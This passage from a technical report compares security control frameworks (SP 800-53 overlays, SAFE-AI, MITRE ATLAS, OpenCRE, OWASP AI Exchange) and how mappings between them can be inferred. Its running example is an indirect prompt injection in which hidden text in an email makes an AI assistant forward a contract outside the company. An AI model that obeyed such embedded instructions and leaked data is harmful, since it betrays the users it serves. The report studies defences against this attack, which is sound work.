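The attack works because of how the model treats text, but the cell for the model is empty and all six controls apply to the software around it. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge in the residual-risk field that this limits how effective the controls can be. That field is probably the most useful part of their table, and the Center's ATT&CK mapping has no equivalent.

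Using the ATLAS field requires more caution. For indirect prompt injection, it holds the parent technique, AML.T0051, which also appears in the rows for direct prompt injection and for content manipulation, in which someone alters a document to deceive the system that reads it. A program that looked up AML.T0051 would collect ten different controls from the three rows, including four that Kressel and colleagues didn't choose for indirect injection. Some of the other ATLAS references match their rows only loosely. For example, the row for configuration errors refers to Active Scanning, which is a way of finding such errors from outside. An engineer with an ATLAS finding should therefore look for the row whose description fits and treat the identifier as a hint.

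Many companies rent their model from a provider. Kressel and colleagues therefore expect controls on AI services to be *hybrid*, with the provider responsible for part of each control and the company using the service responsible for the rest. The company has to document who is responsible for each part. Kressel and colleagues also supply interview questions for assessors, arranged by control and system element, so that an assessor can ask about AC-6 separately for the platform and the model.

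### NIST's overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST is preparing its overlays for AI in a project called COSAiS until October 2026 and COSIS since. The authors of an overlay can change a control's wording, fill in its blanks or add guidance on how to apply it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
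- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The email assistant belongs under both the first and the third, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays where they need to.

In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. Its two examples are a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. NIST develops the overlays in three steps. It maps the attacks in AI 100-2 E2025 to controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors controls to the use case. For the second step, it assumes the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline, a standard set of controls from the catalogue for systems whose failure would do serious harm.

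The outline's entry for least privilege shows what tailoring produces.

| Field | AC-6 in the predictive AI outline, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI system together with its other systems |
| Added discussion | Least privilege applies to services, models, pipelines and AI agents as well as people; the organisation considers giving training pipelines and monitoring agents their own identities, and limits service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
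| Related attack classes | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013 |

NIST leaves the requirement unchanged but adds an explanation of who and what it applies to. This is useful because an administrator who has always thought of AC-6 in terms of employees might not think to limit a training pipeline. NIST works out eleven controls and adds discussion like this to each. It also fills in a blank in one of them, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, by proposing scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that followed the outline might have to adopt controls it doesn't have yet.

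The attack identifiers come from NIST's own taxonomy, and neither of the two under AC-6 is for prompt injection. That makes sense for predictive AI, but it means the company can't use this entry to justify AC-6 as a defence for its assistant.

NIST had planned to release drafts of the general volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the NIST project page still offered only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline, so people securing generative or agentic systems had no NIST overlay to work from.

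NIST's companion Cyber AI Profile adds considerations about AI to the outcomes of CSF 2.0, whereas an overlay adapts controls. For example, under PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions, a profile could state that AI agents hold permissions too, and an overlay could then specify how to apply AC-6 to them. NIST used the second workshop on the profile, on 14 January 2026, to gather comments on the overlay outline.

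### Candidate controls for the email attack

The company can now list candidate controls against the hidden instructions that made its assistant forward a contract. The first six controls below come from SAFE-AI's row for indirect prompt injection. CM-7 comes from its row for excessive agency, and AC-4 from its row for the disclosure of sensitive information. The judgements about this attack follow from what each control requires and could differ for another product.

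| Control | What it stops or limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Messages that break a rule the company can state, such as a ban on text in the same colour as its background | The same instructions in visible, ordinary prose |
| SI-3, Malicious Code Protection | Infected attachments | The hidden passage, which contains no code |
| SI-4, System Monitoring | Lets staff notice the assistant mailing a contract to a new address | The leak, unless the system holds the message until somebody has looked |
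| AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Nothing at the time, though it helps staff work out later which files left | The whole attack |
| CM-5, Access Restrictions for Change | A hijacked assistant changing its own settings or adding tools | Misuse of the tools it already has |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | The leak, if the assistant has no permission to send mail | A hijacked model, which can still put false statements in its summary |
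| CM-7, Least Functionality | Misuse of any tool the company can remove | Misuse of the tools the product needs |
| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Contracts going to addresses outside an approved list | Leaks to approved addresses, and harm inside the company |

Only SI-10 and SI-3 act before the model reads the message, and neither is reliable against plain English. The other controls limit what happens afterward or help people discover it. An engineer who looked only at the row for indirect injection would also have missed CM-7 and AC-4, because Kressel and colleagues mapped them to the attacker's next steps. It is better to map every step of an attack than only the technique it is named after.

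AC-6 and CM-7 look strongest in theory, but this company sells an assistant that sends messages, so it can't simply remove that ability. A more realistic option is the ATLAS mitigation for untrusted data, AML.M0030, which would have the worker confirm any message the assistant is about to send after reading external mail. The nearest match in SP 800-53 is probably AC-4(9), an enhancement for human review of information flows. The company would fill in its blanks with "outgoing messages" and "when the assistant has read external mail". But a worker who has to approve forty messages a day will soon stop reading them, so MITRE recommends matching the amount of human approval to the consequences of the action.

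### Mapped controls and effective controls

Suppose the company implements AC-6 in the usual way, giving the assistant its own account limited to what the worker can do. This also satisfies AML.M0027, an ATLAS mitigation for agents that act on behalf of one user, which includes the rule that such an agent shouldn't have permissions the user lacks. The assessor checks the account and records the control as in place. The attacker then sends the email, and the assistant sends out the contract as before, because the worker, and therefore the assistant, is allowed to open contracts and send mail.

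The mapping is correct. AC-6 is relevant to the attack, and a stricter version of it would have prevented the leak. But the mapping only means that somebody has judged the control relevant to the technique in general. Whether the control makes the attack fail more often or do less damage depends on the product and its settings. To make a mapped control effective, a company has to decide what it must achieve against this attack, configure it accordingly and test the result.

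The team could test the assistant fairly simply by sending a few hundred emails with differently worded hidden instructions to a test mailbox and counting how many contracts leak with the control off and then on. It should also send ordinary mail to see how much legitimate work the control blocks. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes running automated tests of this kind during development for one ATLAS mitigation, the written guidelines that developers give a model.

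The result is valid only for a limited time, because attackers can change their wording once they learn what gets through. In July 2026 MITRE added AI Red Team (AML.M0035) to the mitigations in ATLAS. MITRE recommends retesting a system after its developers have corrected it, turning confirmed failures into tests that they rerun on later versions, and repeating the red-team exercises when the system or the threats change. A row in a mapping has no place for these results, so a company has to keep them somewhere else.

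### Whether tailoring is enough

One objection applies to every mapping in this section. SP 800-53 was written for software in which programmers decide what counts as an instruction and what counts as data. The email attack shows that language models have no such division, which Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes as a structural limitation. If that is right, a control such as SI-10 depends on a boundary that doesn't exist inside the model, and extra guidance won't create it.

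The January outline has an example of this problem under SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands much as defenders identify SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for, say, a name. Database commands have a fixed grammar, so a program has something definite to look for. But a request to forward a contract is ordinary English, and an attacker's version may be identical to a colleague's. NIST wrote the suggestion for predictive systems, where it may well be reasonable, but it wouldn't work for the email assistant.

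NIST generally holds that organisations can manage risks to AI systems with methods similar to those for any software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that the security of AI systems is closely tied to the infrastructure they run on, and that many organisations already have SP 800-53 controls and the processes to assess them. It adds that overlay authors can modify or supplement a control where AI brings a distinct risk. This argument has considerable merit, because problems such as a stolen model file or a compromised software supplier are familiar, and many of the controls in SAFE-AI address problems of this kind. Even AML.M0030, which MITRE wrote specifically for agents, fits into an existing enhancement once someone fills in the blanks.

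NIST also hasn't claimed that the catalogue is complete. In the outline, it invites readers to point out gaps and to propose controls and enhancements that SP 800-53 lacks.

For the email attack, tailoring existing controls works much better against the leak than against the injection. These controls can keep a hijacked assistant from sending a contract to a stranger, but none of the 100 controls in SAFE-AI makes a model ignore instructions in the text it reads. The closest entries in ATLAS are mitigations that act on the model's behaviour, such as written guidelines (AML.M0021) and alignment training (AML.M0022), and MITRE recommends pairing both with guardrails. The overlays for generative AI and agents will therefore be a harder test of NIST's position than the one for predictive AI. To write them, NIST will have to decide what, if anything, belongs in the model cell that Kressel and colleagues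 left empty.

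## How OpenCRE links frameworks through common requirements

SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays each connect one list of attacks to one catalogue of controls. The company with the email assistant also uses an OWASP list and the AI RMF, and its next customer may ask about ISO/IEC 42001. If every pair of frameworks needs its own mapping, the work grows much faster than the number of frameworks. People can avoid most of that work by mapping each framework once to a shared layer, called a hub. OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration) is a hub for security frameworks of all kinds, and its developers have recently begun to cover AI.

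### Pairwise mappings and hubs

Mapping *n* frameworks directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, one for each pair, while mapping each framework to a shared hub takes only *n*. *Improving OpenCRE*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University (Klein Breteler, 2022), puts the number of relevant national and international security standards at over 200, which is far too many to map in pairs.

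| Frameworks | Mappings for every pair | Mappings to a hub | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | The point at which both methods need the same number |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | Sources in OpenCRE in February 2022 |
| 25 | 300 | 25 | Frameworks in OWASP's generative AI crosswalk |
| 200 | 19,900 | 200 | Approximate number of relevant standards |

The difference is clearest when a new framework appears. A 26th framework would need 25 new mappings without a hub and one with it.

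These figures somewhat overstate the hub's advantage. Few people need all 300 pairs, and somebody has to write and maintain the hub's catalogue. A team that only compares ATLAS with SP 800-53 would do less work by mapping one directly to the other. The result would also be more precise, because a link through the hub is inferred from two separate judgements, without anyone comparing the two entries directly.

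Any document can serve as a hub for linking frameworks. In OWASP's crosswalk, the 51 vulnerabilities are in effect the hub, and a reader could go from one of the 25 frameworks to another through a vulnerability that both address. But a control that addresses none of the 51 cannot be linked this way. OpenCRE's developers instead wrote a separate catalogue of topics, and they can add a topic when a framework covers something new.

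### Why OWASP built OpenCRE

OpenCRE belongs to OWASP's Integration Standards project, which aims to help people find their way among security documents. OWASP had a similar problem with its own projects, of which the *OpenCRE* page in its Developer Guide counts 345 as of August 2024. Rob van der Veer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that assesses software, co-founded OpenCRE. He also supervised Klein Breteler's thesis, which is nevertheless quite critical of OpenCRE's early version.

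In 2019 the EU's cybersecurity agency recommended a common repository for shared security measures. Others had already tried to link standards, with little success. Klein Breteler cites a website that mapped standards for internet-connected devices to a fixed set of topics, and considers it impractical because someone had to update it by hand.

OpenCRE's developers wanted to solve two problems besides the number of pairs. Frameworks differ in depth, so a one-line requirement in one may correspond to part of a chapter in another. The developers therefore arranged topics in a hierarchy. Links to a framework can also break or become wrong when its publisher revises it, so the developers encouraged publishers to put OpenCRE's codes in their own documents.

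### Topics, codes and links

A common requirement, or CRE, is a topic with a name and a six-digit code. For example, 633-428 is authentication, and 558-807 is the much narrower "Mutually authenticate application and credential service provider". The digits are more or less random, and Klein Breteler found that they meant nothing to users and suggested removing them from the screen. But they are useful for software because editors can rename a topic or move it in the hierarchy without changing its code. OWASP's LLM01:2025, by contrast, contains a rank and a year, both of which can change in the next edition.

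OpenCRE has three kinds of link.

| Link | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contains (in reverse, "is part of") | A broad topic and a narrower one | "Log integrity" contains log injection prevention |
| Related to | Two topics in different branches | "Monitor unusual activities on the system", under business logic, and "Logging and error handling" |
| Linked to | A topic and an entry in a framework | "Log integrity" and LOG-09, a control for cloud services |

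The hierarchy lets editors link each entry to a topic as broad or narrow as the entry itself. OWASP's cheat sheet on session management covers a whole subject, so it fits a broad topic, while a requirement to end all of a user's sessions when the password changes fits a narrow one. With a flat list of topics, an editor would have to link the cheat sheet to every narrow topic it touches or leave some out.

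In NIST's terms, OpenCRE's hierarchy is a structural mapping and its links to frameworks are a concept crosswalk. A crosswalk link records only that two concepts are related, so OpenCRE's editors could put both AML.T0051 and SI-10 under a topic about checking input. The reader would have to work out what each entry contributes.

Klein Breteler interviewed three employees of Software Improvement Group about an early version of the site, and they found the labels "part of" and "related to" confusing. Three colleagues from one company are a small sample, but one was a security expert, and the site did not explain the terms. Klein Breteler proposed "parent" and "child" for the hierarchy and "refers to" for links to frameworks. "Refers to" is more accurate, because such a link points a reader to a text but does not mean that the text satisfies the requirement.

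Editors also have to decide which entries are too narrow to add. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of almost 1,000 kinds of software flaw, has an entry for programs that fail to recognise that two spellings refer to the same file path. A variant under that entry covers paths with a dot at the end. Klein Breteler argues that the variant would add little if its parent is already in OpenCRE. That is sensible for file paths, but applying the same rule to ATLAS would lose the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection.

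How precisely a link can point depends on how the publisher formats the framework. Klein Breteler found that a link can go straight to a section of a web page if the page's code gives that section an identifier. With a PDF, only links to a page number worked reliably. A link to an ATLAS technique can therefore open the exact entry, while a link into NIST's AI 100-2, a PDF, can at best open the right page.

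### Log integrity as an example

van der Veer, Gasteratos and Skoutaris (2023), in *OpenCRE.org*, follow one control through the catalogue. A developer has to implement LOG-09, on protecting logs, from the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls for cloud services. OpenCRE links LOG-09 to the common requirement "Log integrity", which contains several narrower ones:

- *Log access protection*: limiting who can read or change the logs.
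- *Log injection prevention*: stopping attackers from submitting text that later looks like a genuine log entry.
- *Log time synchronization*: keeping clocks in agreement, so that staff can put events from several machines in order.

Each of these topics has its own links. For log injection, the developer can find the following.

| Resource | What the developer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| NIST's text on the topic | What an organisation should do |
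| An attack pattern from CAPEC, a catalogue of attack methods | How an attacker forges log entries |
| A weakness from MITRE | Which programming mistake makes this possible |
| OWASP's implementation guides | How to write the code correctly, with samples |
| Testing guides | How to check that the code works |
| Settings for testing tools | How to automate the check |

The developer started with one cloud control, LOG-09, and reached six kinds of resource that nobody had mapped to it. The topic would also matter to the company with the email assistant, because its logs contain text from strangers' emails and staff will depend on those logs to find out which contracts left the company.

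A topic is more useful when more frameworks have entries there. Five entries on one topic give a reader ten pairs to compare. If editors have linked only one framework to a topic, the reader can connect that framework to others only through a neighbouring topic.

### From a spreadsheet to a graph

Contributors can supply a mapping as an online spreadsheet. The readme for OWASP's *OpenCRE* software gives one command that downloads a copy for review and another that adds the contents to a database. The public site's main database is PostgreSQL, which stores data in tables. The software also needs Neo4j, a graph database, to compare frameworks.

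A graph database stores items as points and the relationships between them as lines. After an import, each common requirement and each framework entry is a point. A spreadsheet row that pairs LOG-09 with "Log integrity" becomes a line between their points. A program can then easily start at LOG-09 and follow the lines outwards, whereas in a spreadsheet it would have to search all the rows again at every step.

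Publishers can also avoid the spreadsheet. In October 2023, OWASP's *Get your project into OpenCRE today* described two ways for people who run software projects to do this. They can put one specially formatted link in the project's readme, which creates a single entry for the whole project, or make a table of links that connects individual rules or exercises to different topics. In either case, they then ask OpenCRE's maintainers to have the software read the links. The single link takes a minute to add, but a visitor who follows it still has to find the relevant part of the project.

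### Map Analysis

Map Analysis, which OWASP also calls gap analysis, compares two frameworks by searching the graph for paths that start at an entry in one framework, pass through one or more common requirements and end at an entry in the other. Some paths are much better evidence of a connection than others, as a few paths from an entry on log injection show.

| Route | Links | What the two entries have in common |
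|---|---|---|
| Log injection prevention → another entry on log injection | 2 | The same narrow topic |
| Log injection prevention → Log integrity → LOG-09 | 3 | One is about part of the other's subject |
| Log injection prevention → Log integrity → Log time synchronization → an entry on setting clocks | 4 | Both are about trustworthy logs, but doing one doesn't help with the other |

The length of the path between two entries is a reasonable first measure of how closely they are connected, but the direction of each step matters too. A step down from a broad topic leads to part of the same subject. A step up followed by a step down can lead to something the first entry doesn't cover. A "related to" link leads to another branch, where the entries may share only a theme. A scoring rule that counted all these steps equally would rank some weak connections too high.

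The readme doesn't include the rule OpenCRE uses to score a path. Anyone basing a decision on a score should check how the code in their version scores each kind of step, because a change to the rule would change the ranking even if the mappings stayed the same.

With 25 frameworks, people make 25 mappings, but the software has to process 300 pairs. This is worthwhile because computing time costs far less than an expert's. The software calculates the results in advance, and OWASP provides a command that fills in only the missing pairs. An operator who imports new links therefore has to run the calculation again before they appear in Map Analysis.

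### The chatbot and private copies

Users can also ask OpenCRE-Chat questions. The software stores an embedding for each text, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a program can match a question about fake log lines with a section on log injection even if they share few words. The example settings in the readme use two Google Gemini models, one to produce embeddings of 3,072 numbers and another to write answers.

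In a conference programme, OWASP (2024) describes the chatbot as a collaboration with Google that answers more reliably and gives a reference to the relevant text. The reference is probably the more valuable part, because a developer can use it to check the answer. Embeddings from different models can't be compared, so an operator who changes the embedding model usually has to recalculate all of them.

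Organisations can run a private copy of OpenCRE, which OWASP calls myOpenCRE, and add their own documents to it. A single command starts the copy and downloads the public catalogue. The company with the email assistant could import its rule that the assistant must not forward contracts outside the firm, and link the rule to a common requirement on access control. It could then see which public frameworks have entries on the same topic without mapping the rule to each one.

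A company that does this should check the language model settings first. With the example settings, the software would send text to Google to calculate embeddings, and an internal security policy may be confidential. The operator can choose other models or turn embeddings off.

### From web applications to AI

In February 2022, OpenCRE linked eight sources. Five were from OWASP, two were NIST publications, including SP 800-53, and the last was MITRE's list of weaknesses. None was specifically about AI. Klein Breteler examined the top-level topics that year and found that most concerned web application security. Four covered organisational matters such as hiring and risk assessment, and one covered deployment and operations. The organisational and deployment topics came entirely from NIST publications, so they did little to connect NIST's frameworks to those of other organisations.

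This imbalance matters for AI because, in the 2022 catalogue, an organisational control from SAFE-AI, such as PM-12 on insider threats, would have been linked to few entries from other publishers.

OpenCRE has grown since, mostly in general security:

- By September 2023, it included ISO/IEC 27001, the CAPEC attack patterns and NIST's framework for secure software development, according to van der Veer and colleagues.
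- That month, the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) announced the integration of its cloud controls.
- OWASP SAMM, a model for assessing how well an organisation develops secure software, added a link to OpenCRE in each of its streams, as it calls its subdivisions.
- In September 2024, Software Improvement Group (2024) reported that the Dutch government's guidelines for web applications now used OpenCRE to refer to other standards.

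The main addition for AI is the OWASP AI Exchange, which Van der Veer founded in October 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy. It took its present name a year later. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes over 300 pages of advice from more than 170 authors, which anyone may reuse without permission or credit. The Exchange covers every type of AI, including older systems that follow hand-written rules, whereas the OWASP lists discussed earlier cover only language models and agents. Its contributors have supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 70 pages to a European standard for the EU's AI Act.

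The Exchange divides threats by where they arise: in the inputs to a running system, during development, or in the ordinary software and infrastructure around the model. Each threat has a set of controls, which typically include a description, an objective, advice on when and how to apply the control, an estimate of how far it reduces risk, and its limitations. According to the entry on rate limiting, an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute. By comparison, MITRE describes a mitigation in ATLAS in a sentence or two.

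### What AI content OpenCRE holds

In a December 2025 version of its overview, the OWASP AI Exchange was still preparing to provide its content through OpenCRE's chatbot. Publishers of AI security guidance formed MOSAIC on 21 April 2026 to coordinate their work. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy as part of MOSAIC. It builds on OpenCRE and connects terms, controls and concepts across the participating standards. The taxonomy was available in beta on OpenCRE's website and in the Exchange's reference sections.

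By August 2026, the OWASP AI Exchange's descriptions of its links through OpenCRE didn't quite agree. The Exchange said in one place that OpenCRE linked it with "many of the AI security standards", and in another that OpenCRE linked "all AI security controls and threats across standards and guidelines". But its roadmap still listed mapping the Exchange to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and ETSI as work to complete before the summer, so either that work was late or nobody had updated the roadmap.

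The safest reading differs by framework.

| Framework | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Individual controls have links to common requirements about AI, in beta since April |
| SP 800-53 | Linked since 2022 or earlier, as a general catalogue |
| NIST's AI documents | NIST is a founding member of MOSAIC, but mapping the Exchange to NIST was still on the roadmap in August |
| ATLAS | MITRE is not among the founding members that SANS Institute names, and this mapping was also still on the roadmap |
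| OWASP's LLM and agentic lists | Their publisher belongs to MOSAIC, but the announcement doesn't name the lists as linked |

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* includes further alignment with ATLAS, NIST and the LLM list among its aims. That does not mean the links exist yet, so a user who needs ATLAS techniques should search the OpenCRE catalogue for a few identifiers before planning any work around it.

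MOSAIC's members also intend to agree on definitions of words such as safety, security and risk, and MOSAIC's *News & announcements* page lists building on OpenCRE among the next steps. Shared definitions matter more for a hub than for a direct mapping, because someone who compares two frameworks side by side may notice that they use "risk" differently, while separate editors who each link one framework to a topic with "risk" in its name may not.

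### The email attack in OpenCRE

The OWASP AI Exchange treats prompt injection as an input threat. Its *Input threats* page recommends several controls against input threats in general, and at least four of them have a matching common requirement. The names differ slightly because the common requirements also have to suit other frameworks. The page gives enough detail to judge how well each control would work against the hidden instructions in the office worker's mail.

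| Exchange control | Common requirement | Effect on the email attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Monitor inference | Could reveal that the assistant sent a file just after reading outside mail |
| Rate limit | Rate limiting against AI input attacks | Almost none, because one email is enough |
| Model access control | Access control to AI inference | Little, because the worker is an authorised user and the attacker never logs in |
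| Anomalous input handling | Anomalous AI input handling | Uncertain, because the hidden text may read like any other email |

Monitoring is the most promising of the four. The Exchange recommends recording each tool an agent calls, the target, and whether a person approved the action. It also recommends watching for sensitive operations that occur after an agent retrieves outside content, a pattern the contract leak would fit. The Exchange has a more specific control for handling prompt injection in a model's inputs and outputs, which the company would also need to read.

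An engineer would next look for the matching controls in SP 800-53. SI-4, System Monitoring, is the natural counterpart of "Monitor inference". SI-10 is harder to place because two topics could fit. OpenCRE's general topic for input and output verification (503-455) is the better match, since SI-10 includes nothing about statistically unusual input. An editor could also link SI-10 to "Anomalous AI input handling", because the Exchange's control for anomalous input covers invalid as well as unusual input and is also named "input validation".

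If SI-10 is only under the general topic, the engineer who starts from the AI topic will find it only if editors have connected the two topics. If it is under the AI topic, the engineer will find it at once, but may assume that a company with SI-10 in place already looks for unusual text. Both placements are defensible, and a user who sees only the link can't tell what the editor meant by it.

The Exchange explains its reasoning in manually written notes about ISO standards. According to its note on monitoring, two controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, cover the subject fully but lack detail on the patterns that attacks on AI produce. According to its note on rate limiting, ISO/IEC 27002 has no control for it. An engineer can act on these direct comparisons in a way that isn't possible with a bare link. But a hub is meant to replace such pairwise work,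 and the Exchange has to revisit each comparison whenever ISO changes its text.

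## What can be inferred by following links from one framework to another

A hub saves work only if people can learn something about two entries from the links that connect them through it. If entry A links to topic B, and B links to entry C, users will tend to treat A and C as related, although nobody has compared them. A relationship inferred through one or more intermediate entries is called a transitive mapping.

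NIST offers the same inference in its OLIR Catalog, under the name *derived relationship mappings*. In an example from Keller and colleagues, a user compares the CSF with SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. Both link to SP 800-53, so the user can connect them through that catalogue. Requirement 3.4.1 of SP 800-171, on baseline configurations and inventories, leads to the control CM-8, System Component Inventory, which leads to four CSF outcomes. Two of them, ID.AM-01 and ID.AM-02, fit well because they are about hardware and software inventories. The other two fit less well. PR.PS-03 is about maintaining and replacing hardware, and DE.CM-09 is about monitoring systems for signs of trouble, which 3.4.1 doesn't require. A program that only follows links would list all four in the same way.

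### What follows from two set-theory links

Set-theory relationships are precise enough for a reader to work out what two links together imply. In the table below, the row gives the relationship of A to B, the column gives the relationship of B to C, and the cell lists every relationship that A could have to C. "None" means "no relationship". The table omits "equal" because if A equals B, A has the same relationship to C as B does.

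| | B is a subset of C | B intersects with C | B is a superset of C | B has no relationship to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is a subset of B** | Subset | Subset, intersects or none | Anything | None |
| **A intersects with B** | Subset or intersects | Anything | Superset, intersects or none | Superset, intersects or none |
| **A is a superset of B** | Anything except none | Superset or intersects | Superset | Superset, intersects or none |
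| **A has no relationship to B** | Subset, intersects or none | Subset, intersects or none | None | Anything |

Only four of the sixteen cells contain a single answer, and only five guarantee that A and C share any content at all.

The most useful case is two subset links in a row. The ATLAS sub-technique for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001, is a subset of AML.T0051, which is a subset of OWASP's LLM01:2025. A tester can therefore file any finding under AML.T0051.001 as an instance of LLM01:2025 without comparing the two texts. A superset link followed by an "intersects with" link also gives a usable result. If A contains all of B, and B shares something with C, then A and C share it too.

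If A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, we can't infer how A relates to C. For example, let A be {1,2,3,4}, B be {4,5,6,7} and C be {7,8,9}. A and B share 4, and B and C share 7, but A and C have nothing in common. If C is {3,4} instead, it still intersects with B, because they share 4 and each contains something the other lacks, but C now lies entirely inside A. Both links are correct and have the same type in each case, but A and C are related differently.

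The table also assumes that both links compare the same sort of content. If one mapper compared A with B by meaning and another compared B with C by effect, the two links describe different sets and the table doesn't apply. The links must also be read in the right direction. If a program reads one "subset of" row backwards, a chain that shows A is contained in C will no longer show any relationship between them. This mistake is easy to make because NIST's guides illustrate direction inconsistently.

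Even two "equal" links are weaker in practice than in the table. Keller and colleagues warn that two elements may not be identical even when the derived relationship between them rests on "equal", and that implementing one doesn't mean complying with the other. Mappers call entries equal when the differences seem unimportant for their purpose. Small differences can add up over two links, and the two mappings may have been made for different purposes.

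### Topics broader than both entries

When a hub topic is broader than both of the entries linked to it, the first entry is a subset of the topic and the topic is a superset of the second. The table lists the result of this combination as "anything", meaning that the links don't determine how the two entries relate to each other.

When people use OWASP's list as a hub, LLM01:2025 covers NIST's classes for both direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) and indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). An engineer who starts from AML.T0051.001 and goes through LLM01:2025 will therefore reach both. NISTAML.015 is nearly the same attack as AML.T0051.001. In NISTAML.018, however, the attacker types the prompt, so screening incoming email would not stop it. Both links are of the same type, so the engineer has to read the entries to tell which attack is which.

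The problem is worse when a topic is very broad. Keller and colleagues compare a CSF outcome about managing identities and credentials with the SP 800-53 control IA-7, Cryptographic Module Authentication, which specifies one small part of that outcome. Another framework's rule about closing the accounts of departing staff would fit under the same outcome. Following the links would then connect that rule to cryptographic modules.

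Inferences are safer when the linking topic is narrow. If topic B is a subset of both entries A and C, then A and C must share at least all of B. That overlap may be small, since two long chapters on AI security could both contain a paragraph on rate limiting and have little else in common. But because the overlap is guaranteed, the editors of a hub have good reason to link entries to the narrowest topics they can.

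Knowing how much two entries overlap would settle some of the remaining cases. If A and C each cover more than half of B, they must overlap, because two parts that large can't fit inside B separately. NIST's strength scores don't provide this information, because they record an expert's general impression of similarity rather than the share of B that an entry covers.

Secure Controls Framework, whose catalogue works as a hub with typed links, publishes strength scores for those links. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links the risk Broken Access Control to the catalogue's continuous monitoring control, MON-01, with the type "intersects with" and a strength of 3. Anyone who continued from MON-01 to another framework's entry on monitoring would probably learn very little about access control. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-218* (2026)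 has a stronger link, with a score of 8, between a practice on defining security requirements and the control CPL-01. This link is a better starting point, but its type is also "intersects with", so following a second link of that type from CPL-01 would still not show whether the entries at either end overlap.

### How errors accumulate

Mappers make mistakes, and a longer chain of links has more places for one. If each link has a 0.9 probability of being correct and mistakes are independent, the probability that all three links in a chain are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. More than a quarter of such chains would therefore contain at least one incorrect link.

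| Links in the chain | Probability that all are correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | Two entries under one OpenCRE topic |
| 3 | 0.73 | One entry under a topic, the other under its parent |
| 4 | 0.66 | Two entries under neighbouring topics with the same parent |
| 6 | 0.53 | A step-by-step chain from a regulation to a tool's settings |

The last row comes from a conference talk in which van der Veer (2026) set out the chain that people in security need to understand: regulation, business risk, requirement, code example, vulnerability, test method and tool configuration. Following this chain one link at a time would be risky at these odds. A hub helps because a regulation and a tool setting linked to the same topic are only two links apart.

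The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and mistakes are rarely independent. An editor who misunderstands a topic may link several entries to it wrongly, so bad links tend to occur together. For three links, though, this can't change the result much. The probability that all three are correct lies between 0.70, if no two mistakes ever fall in the same chain, and 0.90, if all three links are always wrong together. If mistakes were independent, each link would have to be correct about 96.5% of the time for the probability that all three are correct to reach 0.9.

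A second route between the same two entries raises the chance that at least one route is fully correct. For two three-link routes that share no links and whose mistakes are independent, that chance is about 0.93. The second route adds less if it shares a link with the first, such as the one from A to its topic, and routes through a hub often do.

None of these figures is the probability that A and C are related. Every link in the chain from {1,2,3,4} to {7,8,9} was correct, but the two ends had nothing in common. A chain with a bad link also sometimes connects two entries that an expert would have paired anyway.

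### Links that change kind or have no type

Many useful chains start with an attack, pass through a safeguard and end at an outcome. For the hijacked email assistant, SAFE-AI links AML.T0051 to AC-6, Least Privilege, and AC-6 clearly helps an organisation achieve the CSF outcome PR.AA-05 on access permissions. The first link means that the control may limit the damage from the attack, and the second means that it contributes to the outcome. A reader can infer only that a company working towards PR.AA-05 will probably adopt a control that could, in some configurations, reduce the harm from the attack. The company could achieve PR.AA-05 and still lose the contract through prompt injection, just as it could with AC-6 in place.

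Following links from an attack to a safeguard and then to another attack is even less informative. SAFE-AI also lists AC-6 as a control against the loss of a model, so a chain through AC-6 would connect hidden text in an email with the theft of a model file. These attacks have little in common except that both do more harm where permissions are loose.

Even when every link has the same label, Scarfone and colleagues caution readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. In NIST's definition, support can be partial, so A might help with one part of B while C depends on a different part. The properties that NIST lets mappers add to links help show what carries over. If achieving C requires B, and achieving B requires A, then achieving C requires A, so "integral to" carries over from one link to the next. "Example of" is weaker because if A is one of several ways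 to achieve B, then A is optional for C as well, even if B is essential.

A link with no stated type could mean any kind of relationship, so two of them in a row imply nothing that a reader could put in the table. The reader can only hope that entries on the same subject are related. The Art of Service's *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings*, a vendor's review of its own data, gives an example of how this goes wrong. Controls that restrict access in eight other frameworks had been mapped to a criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" in C5, a German standard for cloud services. That criterion requires the provider to tell customers within 72 hours when someone has accessed their data, and doesn't restrict access. Following links through it would connect password rules in one framework to notification duties in another.

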